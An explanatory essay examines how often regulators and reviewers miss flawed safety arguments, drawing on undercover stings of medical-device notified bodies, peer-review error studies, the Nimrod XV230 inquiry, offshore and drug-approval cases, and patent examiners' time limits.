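In 2012, reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a British medical journal, tried a similar test on Europe's notified bodies. They invented an all-metal hip implant, the Changi, modelled on one that had been recalled in 2010 over safety concerns. The dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The strongest defeater was therefore already in the dossier, and a reviewer only had to read it and take it seriously.

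The reporters asked 14 of the 78 notified bodies, in five countries, what certification would cost, and eventually submitted the dossier to one. *Undercover action*, by the BMJ's editor (Godlee, 2012), reports that this body was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. None of the 14 issued a certificate.

Some later accounts go further. The chair of a House of Commons committee told Parliament that notified bodies in both Slovakia and the Czech Republic "were prepared to approve it" (Hansard 2013). Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approval in both countries. But Godlee was closer to the investigation and mentions only one submission, so the safest count is one favourable opinion on the design from one body that had the dossier. The other 13 conversations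 are evidence about the bodies' attitudes. For example, only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, and many couldn't say what form one should take.

Several of the organisations involved objected to how the newspaper had portrayed them. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reported that SGS, whose Budapest office the reporters had approached, said its technical review would have found the problems with an all-metal hip and the device would not have received a CE mark. A Hungarian government inquiry found that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, they knew the risks and had too little data to go further.

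These replies are reasonable for the bodies that never got the dossier, because a sales conversation isn't an assessment. The reply about later review is less convincing for the body that had the dossier and was happy with the design. Only manufacturing documents and a factory visit remained, and these mostly concern whether a company can make the product as designed. The visit would certainly have stopped the Changi, because there was no factory. But a real manufacturer with a clean factory and the same toxic design might have passed.

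When reporters for The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) also asked about success rates, an agent in Hong Kong who worked with a Slovak notified body claimed that all his clients had won approval, and the general manager of a Czech body's Seoul office said it had never had a rejection. These were sales pitches, and the Seoul office later admitted that there might have been "exaggerated explanation". Even if the claims were true, they wouldn't show how often reviewers miss a bad argument. The Hong Kong agent said he went through each file before the notified body saw it, so a perfect record might mean that he had fixed or turned away the bad ones.

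Two years later, Jet Schouten, a Dutch television reporter, presented a net bag for mandarin oranges to notified bodies as a vaginal mesh, an implant that supports weakened pelvic tissue. She approached three of them, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Columbia Journalism Review's *Under the skin of ICIJ's Implant Files* (2018) reports that her dossier claimed the mesh was similar to approved devices, all of which had publicly known safety problems and one of which wasn't a vaginal mesh. The dossier also stated that the implant would seriously and permanently injure about a third of the women who received it.

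None of them questioned the injury figure, according to Schouten. They did point out fixable faults, such as information that hadn't been translated into enough languages. The main obstacle was again the factory inspection. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Polémique sur les DM le SNITEM répond* reported the French device industry association's reply that the netting never received a CE mark and had only been accepted for review. One of the association's directors said the file wouldn't have survived the first five minutes of the first audit. That may be right, but the bodies had already looked closely enough to notice missing translations. They appear to have first checked whether the file was complete, and nobody can say whether they would later have asked why a third of patients would be maimed.

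### Few experiments use safety arguments

Stings show what happened to one or two submissions. An experiment could give the same flawed safety case to many reviewers and count how many found the flaws, but such experiments are very rare. Cost may be one reason. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that reviewing safety arguments is manual work that requires expensive expertise.

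The closest evidence is a small exercise by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases and marked all the reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a final list. Two of the cases concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. The team chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

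In the first air traffic case, a proposal to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, one reader flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18. Together they found 29 different ones, and only four appeared on both lists. Part of the mismatch arose because one reader stopped marking a recurring weak inference after the first few times, while the other marked every instance. But when the category containing that inference is left out, one reader has ten fallacies and the other three, with none in common.

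The faults were often mundane. The case gave four premises for its claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three were that someone had specified various parts of the training, which could be true even if the training were useless.

The readers agreed more about the second air traffic case, which covered all of European airspace. One version of the argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, which leaves out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region. Both readers caught this omission. In the waste case, one reader found nothing wrong and the other marked three faults, one of which they later agreed was sound reasoning.

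Greenwell and colleagues wanted a list of common fallacies, and had two people read independently because they would find more of them. The study wasn't meant to measure a miss rate, and it can't provide one, because there was no complete list of faults to check the readers' findings against. A fallacy in a safety case doesn't make the system unsafe, or necessarily justify rejecting the safety case. Still, the exercise gives a reason to doubt that one careful reader is enough. The reader who found the greater variety of faults in the first case also had more experience with logic, so training might explain some of the difference.

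Later work for NASA surveyed practice more than it tested reviewers. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) collected evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of safety cases and similar arguments from more than 50 publications and from interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined techniques that could help reviewers by calculating how confident they should be in an argument's conclusion. They found that the techniques could produce implausible results, and that the inventors usually offered a worked example rather than a controlled experiment or a historical test.

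### An analogy from journal peer review

Medical journals have run the missing kind of experiment on their own reviewers. In a trial published in 1998, the BMJ sent reviewers hundreds of copies of a research paper with errors inserted, without telling them it was a fake, as Godlee recalls. Those who responded commented on an average of about two of the paper's eight weaknesses.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger study in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to different kinds of training or to none, and gave them three papers to review. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection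 found more errors than those who didn't.

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid volunteers who spend a few hours on a paper. They can't visit the laboratory, and an editor makes the decision. HSE's specialists work in a team and can question the operator for months, so it would be wrong to conclude that regulators also miss about 70% of bad arguments.

The experiments also counted errors, whereas a miss rate counts whole arguments. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, and that the chances are independent. If an argument had nine such errors, the reviewer would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, but if it had one, the reviewer would miss it 71% of the time. A safety case with many faults might therefore be easier to catch than a polished one that omits a single hazard. Adding reviewers would help catch the second kind, but slowly. Three equally skilled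 reviewers would all miss the single error 36% of the time if their chances of noticing it were independent, and more often if they shared training and blind spots.

### Banks' risk models and actual defaults

Banking provides a different kind of test, because events show whether a bank's argument was right. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called *capital*, so that it can absorb losses. The international rules known as Basel II let a bank calculate how much capital it needed using its own model of how likely borrowers were to default, once its supervisor had approved the model. A lower estimate of risk generally meant a lower capital requirement, so the bank had a financial reason to be optimistic.

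Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual loans to see how this worked in Germany. Banks moved their loans onto the new system one portfolio at a time, so the economists could compare loans under the approved models with loans still under the standard rules, where the bank's own estimate didn't affect its capital.

The approved models predicted too few defaults. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans made under the standard rules, but the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting was greater at banks that stood to gain more from it.

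This evidence is stronger than the stings in one respect, because it involves real arguments and real supervisors. The comparison group also makes it harder to blame the financial crisis, which affected both kinds of loan. But the study doesn't give the share of bad models that supervisors accepted, because it has no sample of rejected models and an average error across many loans doesn't show which models a supervisor should have refused. Some models may also have been sound when supervisors approved them, and banks may have fed them flattering inputs later. If so, the failure was in monitoring after approval.

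The size of the error also helps explain how supervisors could overlook it. Suppose a bank predicts that 1.5% of its 1,000 borrowers will default this year, but the true rate is 2.3%. It expects 15 defaults and gets about 23. If the bank's prediction were correct, bad luck would still produce 23 or more defaults about 3% of the time, so a supervisor could suspect the prediction was wrong but couldn't prove it. With 100 borrowers, the bank would expect one or two defaults and get two or three, a difference too small to detect. The economists could see the pattern because they had data from many banks.

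### Why safety cases still have no miss rate

One of the three boards GAO tested approved its fictitious protocol, but three boards are too few to estimate how often boards miss a bad argument. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 91%. GAO instead picked boards with light paperwork, which may have made approval more likely, and tested them with a single protocol. The result does show that a board can unanimously approve a protocol whose licensed researcher, FDA clearance and animal tests are all made up. The reporters who tested the notified bodies never took an application through to a final decision, so even a rough percentage for those bodies would be misleading.

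A sting on an offshore regulator would be much harder to arrange. An ethics board or a notified body can review a file from a company it has never heard of, but HSE would expect to know about a new platform in the North Sea. The investigators would need a real operator's help, and probably the regulator's permission to plant errors in a genuine safety case. They would also have to submit about 92 bad arguments to estimate a miss rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points. That is more than six years' worth of new safety cases at NOPSEMA's 2025 rate.

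Waiting for events, as the banking study did, won't work either. Suppose operators claim that each platform has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year, when the real chance is 1 in 10,000. For a fleet of 250 platforms over 20 years, the expected number of disasters would be 0.05 at the claimed rate and 0.5 at the real rate. Even at the real rate, there is a 61% chance that no disaster happens.

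An experiment with planted errors avoids the wait, but someone has to decide what counts as an error. A wrong calculation or a missing test report is easy to classify, but competent assessors can disagree about whether a stronger blast wall is reasonably practicable. A test limited to clear-cut faults could measure how often assessors miss those, but the result wouldn't apply to the judgements that many acceptance decisions depend on.

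## What do accident inquiries and evaluations say about accepted arguments?

Nobody has measured how often reviewers miss bad safety cases, but official inquiries have found out how some bad ones were accepted. Investigators can question the people who signed them and compare what was approved with what later happened. Governments have also evaluated whole regimes, mostly by asking whether an industry became safer once its firms had to write safety cases.

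### A safety case signed off unread

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't get to that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire suppression.

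The danger had built up in stages. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and its successor extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. From 2002, military regulations required a safety case, which should have exposed the danger of combining these features. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who conducted an independent inquiry for the Ministry of Defence, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

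Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, by then the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

According to Haddon-Cave's summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the customer signed off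 the work "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

BAE's silence at the meetings would have mattered less if the project team and QinetiQ had read its reports. The project team didn't read them carefully. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Checking completeness is the easiest of the four review tasks, and it would have been enough to show that the work was unfinished.

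The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the duct fire as "Tolerable". This last mistake was the ministry's own, although Haddon-Cave called the safety case "entirely outsourced" in the speech. The team was BAE's customer, wrote the final phase and signed off BAE's phases. The Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator that might have refused the case, didn't exist until 2010.

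Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A safety case is supposed to start from the opposite assumption. Anyone who believes the aircraft is already safe will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. But Nimrods had also leaked fuel during those 30 years, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, the hot-air duct on another Nimrod burst.

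Pressure to cut costs was another distraction. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, says the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

### What Haddon-Cave wanted to change

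Haddon-Cave thought many other military safety cases had similar faults. Project teams routinely outsourced them to consultants, some of whom might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had little say. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, nobody had helped with the safety case and very few people knew it existed. Auditors tended to check how a case had been produced rather than its substance, so a badly reasoned case could pass if its writers had followed the procedure.

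Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that they were meant to manage risk rather than assume safety. He said they should be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. He also borrowed a suggestion from the York University researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. To argue that the risks are controlled, an author has to say which risks remain and what is controlling them.

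Writing safety cases in-house would make it more likely that the writers know the aircraft, but it wouldn't provide an independent reader. Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own the risk case for each aircraft type, which could leave the regulator judging its own argument. Kelly had warned that a safety case needs someone skilled enough to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to develop it, and that the challenger is too often missing.

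The review still influences the armed forces. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for air systems, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. In NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), the engineering director of the ministry's equipment organisation said the review was as relevant as when it came out, and warned that today's "significant resource challenges" must not become a distraction.

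The Nimrod's reviewers had an unfinished document. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares it with a butcher's food safety plan that looked finished but was wrong. The butcher claimed to cool meat at a physically impossible speed, and left out the handling of bought-in products, which later caused an outbreak of disease. Environmental health officers inspected the business and noticed neither fault, though they could have found the first just by reading the plan.

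### Doubts about the review

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's web page, argues that Haddon-Cave wrongly dated the decline of military airworthiness to 1998, although he had evidence tracing it to a policy developed in 1987. The regulations had required a continuous safety case for the Nimrod, but the project team leader inherited none. On this account, the team leader did more than his predecessors by commissioning one, however badly his staff managed it. If the critic is right, the budget cuts after 1998 explain less than Haddon-Cave thought, but the finding that QinetiQ signed without reading doesn't depend on the date.

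The inquiry also had limited powers. According to the London Review of Books, it had no statutory basis and worked from ministry premises, although the government called it independent. No criminal court tested its criticisms of individuals. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* describes a book by the mother of one of the dead, which says RAF police thought there might be enough evidence to charge a former head of the project team. But nearly everyone the investigators approached refused to give a statement, and the family learned there was no realistic prospect of a conviction.

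Haddon-Cave disagreed with the coroner about where the fuel had probably come from. He also rejected the coroner's recommendation to ground the fleet until certain repairs were done, saying it rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP. The dispute about the fuel matters little for judging the safety case, since an adequate assessment of the hot duct would have had to consider every likely source.

### Consultants and auditors on the railways

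Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail collision, which happened while Railtrack was still accepting train operators' safety cases. An assistant chief inspector of railways told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and that they had to be written in-house with everyone involved. The consultancy Entec argued in a report commissioned by Cullen that employees who helped to produce a safety case would be more committed to it.

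Major Holden, a former railway inspector, was more worried about the auditors. He said they tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He thought this might be partly because they lacked skill and partly because they believed an audit only had to check whether the operator was following its accepted safety case. Auditors therefore seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

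If Holden was right, a mistake that gets past the first reviewer can become the standard for later checks. For example, an operator's accepted safety case might require drivers to take a refresher course every three years when the route's confusing signals call for one every year. An auditor who found that every driver had taken the course on time would report full compliance, but no number of such audits would provide evidence that three years was a safe interval.

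These were the opinions of two experienced witnesses, neither of whom had counted the bad safety cases. Cullen himself commented on their length. He thought safety cases tended to become bureaucratic and could leave out the detailed assessment of each risk, as long as they identified the operator's methods and where to find the details. A shorter case is easier to read, but a reviewer who never asks for the details will see only the operator's summary of its own reasoning.

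### Two approvals before offshore blowouts

In August 2009, oil and gas began leaking from a well at Montara, in the Timor Sea off north-western Australia. Everyone on the installation got away safely, but the leak lasted more than ten weeks. The operator, PTTEP Australasia, had needed the Northern Territory's Department of Resources to approve its plans for the well. The safety case for the installation went separately to a national regulator.

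The operator had left the well suspended for several months before returning to finish it. The cement at the bottom, which was supposed to hold back the oil, was faulty. The operator had planned to fit two pressure-containing caps higher up but fitted only one, which its crew removed before the blowout. The manufacturer hadn't designed the caps as barriers against a blowout.

The government's commission of inquiry, led by David Borthwick, put most of the blame on the operator, but also found that the department should not have approved the 2009 drilling programme, because the programme fell short of sensible oilfield practice. It criticised the department for taking a minimal view of its responsibilities. A careful reader of the plans could have asked whether the caps were suitable barriers, which is a question about the argument. Discovering that a cap was missing would have taken an inspection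 or a close check of the operator's records. Australia later gave the review of wells to its national offshore regulator, which became NOPSEMA in 2012.

The second approval came in 2009, when the US Minerals Management Service approved BP's plan for dealing with oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. The next year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge spill. The plan listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters among the local wildlife, although none of them live in the Gulf. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. The presidential commission on the disaster found that BP had copied material from a government website without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. The commission criticised BP for being careless and the agency for not scrutinising the plan seriously.

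The walruses are evidence that the reader either didn't know the Gulf or didn't read that page closely, because anyone who did both would have questioned them. They had nothing to do with the explosion, and deleting them wouldn't have improved the response. BP's claim that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day was a more serious fault. Skimming vessels recovered about 3% of the roughly 4.9 million barrels spilled, or about 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, which is less than a third of what BP had claimed for a single day. To catch this error, a reviewer would have had to ask how much oil the equipment could collect in real seas, once the oil had spread out.

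### Did the British offshore regime reduce risk?

By contrast, the official evaluation of Britain's offshore safety cases was favourable. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combined two studies by its own staff with three by researchers at Aberdeen University. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the regulations would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, including writing the safety cases and the resulting work on installations. This was near the bottom of the range HSE's economists had predicted.

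HSE also looked at 13 safety cases that contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. By those figures, the expected number of deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old production platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The other ten installations together reduced expected deaths by only about 0.5 a year.

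These numbers are forecasts that HSE took from the safety cases themselves. An operator who overestimated the benefit of a new fire wall would have made the regime look more effective. The study can't show whether the reviewers accepted sound arguments, because its results depend on the numbers in those arguments being right. HSE also said that the reduction was probably not due to the regulations alone.

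HSE's correspondence with operators is better evidence that someone read the documents. By the end of March 1995, its assessors had sent 13 written notes about problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent it. In a limited sample of notes, almost 45% concerned engineering and 40% the analysis of hazards and risks. Some operators responded by installing new equipment or improving the fire protection of escape routes. Nimrod's reviewers asked almost nothing by comparison. However, the notes can't show what HSE's assessors missed.

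HSE thought the prospect of review might improve safety as much as the review itself. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". Others complained about bureaucracy or doubted the value of the numerical risk assessments. Companies often hired contractors to do these assessments because they lacked the expertise themselves, so the most technical part of the argument could be the part the operator understood least.

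Workers were also positive. Of the 1,102 who returned a questionnaire, 72% said that requiring every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. But more than a fifth of the sample believed that HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases, and almost a quarter thought that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements. Some of the confidence may therefore have come from misunderstanding how the system worked.

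The 2015 safety case regulations require the government to assess periodically whether they have met their objectives, and whether a system with less regulation could meet them. This is a sensible test of the regulations as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of HSE's assessments from that of the operators' own preparation, or of the inspections and specific rules that apply to the same installations.

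### Why neither kind of evidence settles the matter

Inquiries into disasters such as Nimrod, Deepwater Horizon or the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cover only failures, so they cannot show on their own whether consultants make safety cases worse. Suppose that consultants write 80 of every 100 safety cases, and that theirs are exactly as good as the rest. About eight in ten inquiries would then find that consultants had written the safety case, which could be mistaken for evidence against them. A fair test would also count the safety cases they wrote for installations that never had an accident.

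Inquiries also miss every bad safety case that never led to an accident, so the number of disasters with bad safety cases is weak evidence of how many bad ones reviewers have accepted.

Another problem is hindsight, because an investigator knows which hazard killed people, whereas the reviewer had to pick it out from all the others. It is easier to call the Nimrod's duct plainly intolerable after the fire. But some faults are clear without hindsight, such as an adviser signing off reports without reading them, or a plan for the Gulf of Mexico listing walruses, which don't live there. Inquiries criticise reviewers most persuasively when they find faults of this kind.

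In before-and-after evaluations, it is hard to separate the effects of regulations from other effects of the accident that prompted them. Piper Alpha led to the safety case regulations, but it also frightened the industry and led to the rules on shutdown valves. The Aberdeen researchers put the industry's total spending after the disaster at £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion by the end of 1995. They attributed only about half of this to the safety case regulations, though companies struggled to separate one reason for spending from another. When the researchers asked 21 companies what had shaped their safety management systems, nine credited the regulations with a direct influence. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report, which had recommended the regulations.

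The choice of start date can bias a before-and-after comparison in either direction. Some companies made improvements early because they knew the regulations were coming, so a comparison that starts when the regulations took effect would miss part of the benefit. A comparison of deaths that starts in 1988 would include the 167 on Piper Alpha, so almost any later period would look better, even if the regulations had achieved nothing.

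To isolate the effect of acceptance, researchers would need to compare firms that must persuade a reviewer with similar firms that only have to write the argument. British onshore chemical plants nearly fit the second group because they submit safety reports that nobody formally accepts, but their hazards and workforces differ too much from those offshore for a simple comparison.

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) describes the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor", but doesn't conclude that they are ineffective. Few safety cases are public, funding is scarce, and controlled studies are lacking. The paper points out that a safety case always has some effect, if only because it uses money that could have paid for other safety work, so the useful question is whether it does more good than the alternatives. It recommends setting out rival theories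 of how safety cases work and looking for observations that would distinguish between them. For example, if the benefit comes mainly from writing the argument, operators should find and fix about as many hazards when nobody can reject it as when somebody can, but they should fix fewer if the benefit comes from expecting a sceptical reader.

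## What happens when reviewers lack time, staff or expertise?

An accident inquiry can establish that a reviewer signed reports without reading them, but it cannot establish whether that reviewer would have judged better with another week. The US Patent and Trademark Office offers a much closer test of whether time affects judgment, because it regularly cuts the hours its reviewers get for each case.

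### Patent examiners and their shrinking hours

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly on an invention, which must be new and not obvious to people in the field. The applicant describes the invention and sets out the rights claimed. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications (the *prior art*) and decides whether the claims meet the legal requirements. A case can stay open for several years, but the examiner spends only 19 hours on it on average, including the time to answer the applicant's arguments.

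Patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't explain why it fails must grant the patent. A proper rejection takes a search and a reasoned letter, whereas a grant needs almost no justification. Examiners who run out of time are therefore likely to grant patents by mistake more often than they reject them by mistake.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested this prediction in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, using the office's promotion system. The office sets an examiner's hours per application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. The hours fall by about half between GS-7, the lowest grade in the study, and GS-14, the highest. They fall from 45.1 to 23.4 for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for simple tools such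 as hammers.

Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because lenient people might be likelier to win promotion or to stay in the job. Frakes and Wasserman instead followed the same examiners as they rose through the grades. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, or according to who has a backlog, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better inventions. Promotions also come at different points in different careers, which makes it possible to separate their effect from that of experience. In simplified form, the statistical model is

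chance of a grant = examiner + year + grade + experience

Each term raises or lowers the chance. The examiner term accounts for a person's general leniency, and the year term accounts for changes across the whole office. Because an examiner gains a year of experience with each calendar year, the model groups experience into two-year bands to separate the effects of experience and calendar year. The grade term is then the effect of promotion, including the loss of hours. The data covered more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and about 9,000 examiners.

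In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, a set of written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman reported the published finding that an examiner's grant rate was 13% to 29% higher, in relative terms, at GS-14 than at GS-7. In a manuscript of the study, Frakes and Wasserman put the rise at 18.6 percentage points without an experience term in the model and 10.3 points with one. Wasserman later added five more years of data and found a rise of about 19 points.

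### Is it really the lost time?

Promotion could make examiners more lenient for other reasons, but higher pay is unlikely to be one of them. Examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates tend to fall the longer they stay in it. After an examiner reaches GS-14, the grant rate rises at first and then gradually falls. By the ninth year in the grade, it is more than five percentage points lower than when the examiner arrived.

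Weaker supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own decisions, so they may take less care when nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rise after earlier promotions, which bring no new authority. Supervisors may still informally review work less closely after those promotions, and Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

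The grounds on which examiners reject inventions are better evidence. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why a competent person would have put them together. Obviousness made up about 45% of the rejections the study counted, and its share was five percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. A shortage of time explains better than laziness why examiners would neglect this ground in particular.

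The decline in grant rates within each grade also suggests that examiners get better at finding reasons to reject. Each promotion then reduces their time per application, so the office gives its most skilled examiners the least time. That may be sensible if they work faster, but grant rates wouldn't jump at each promotion if the extra skill fully made up for the lost time.

### Are the extra patents invalid?

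A higher grant rate isn't necessarily worse, because junior examiners might reject good inventions and stop doing so once promoted. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these inventions, 44% won approval from both foreign offices. Patents that an examiner had granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to win both approvals than those granted at GS-7.

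If the average pass rate falls by seven points, the rate for the extra patents alone must be much lower. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and 45% of those patents, or 27, would pass in both Europe and Japan. At GS-14 the same examiner grants 70, and 38% of them, again about 27, would pass. The ten extra grants therefore add almost no patents that those more thorough offices would accept. If 50 of the 100 applications were bad, ten more bad grants would raise the miss rate by 20 points.

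That is only a rough illustration, because the study estimated the two changes on different samples. A foreign refusal doesn't prove that the US patent is invalid, and Frakes and Wasserman call their benchmark imperfect. But the foreign refusals make it hard to argue that the busier examiners were merely correcting their earlier strictness.

A later working paper, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman 2020), supports the time explanation with more precise data. It uses the exact date of each examiner's promotion to study patents on approved drugs. After a promotion, an examiner's secondary patents, which cover features such as whether a drug comes as a capsule or a gel, were ten percentage points less likely to be valid. Patents on the active ingredient itself, which examiners can check more easily with good tools for searching chemical structures, did not become less likely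 to be valid. In 2010 the office gave every examiner two extra hours per application, without promoting anyone, and the validity of secondary patents rose.

But the fall in validity after a promotion lasted no more than about a year. Examiners apparently learn to work with fewer hours, so some of the damage from a cut in time may be temporary. A regulator that keeps cutting review time, or keeps losing experienced staff, wouldn't see that recovery.

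### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines also limit a reviewer's time, and they apply even when one case is much harder than the rest. Since 1992, the FDA has reviewed new drugs under agreements that let it collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting time targets. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, and the fees paid for about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on these reviews that year, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

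In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later. About 14% were withdrawn or got a new *boxed warning*, a prominent notice of serious risk on the label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. That would leave few other approvals to compare them with. But the data the FDA released put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group.

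Carpenter corrected the study in July. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" itself. On the revised figures, 15% of the 88 deadline drugs had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the other 226. The FDA's own count was less striking:

| | 88 deadline approvals | 226 other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
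| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. If deadlines had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 19% of the time for withdrawals and about 40% of the time for boxed warnings. But with only 11 withdrawals in total, the test could easily miss a real effect. In the FDA's figures, a deadline drug was still about twice as likely to be withdrawn.

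Carpenter and the FDA largely agreed about the deadline drugs. Carpenter's 15% is about 13 drugs with a severe problem, which fits the FDA's 5 withdrawals and 10 warnings if a couple of drugs had both. They disagreed about the comparison group of 226 drugs, which the FDA was not accused of rushing. Carpenter's 5% implies that about 11 of these had severe problems, whereas the FDA counted 19 with boxed warnings alone. The strength of the result therefore depends on which warnings should be counted in the comparison group.

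Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question over a longer period and with more measures of harm, including safety alerts. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more problems afterwards. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the harm may arise late in the review, when officials should be settling the label warnings and the plans for managing risks. A drug that deserved approval could therefore reach patients with inadequate warnings.

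They also explain why an agency might accept this trade-off. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and may reduce the agency's funding, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

The main difficulty is that a drug with worrying data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to cause harm later, even if the deadline didn't affect the reviewer's judgement. Carpenter and colleagues used matching to compare drugs that were similar in other respects, but reviewers may have had doubts that don't appear in the data.

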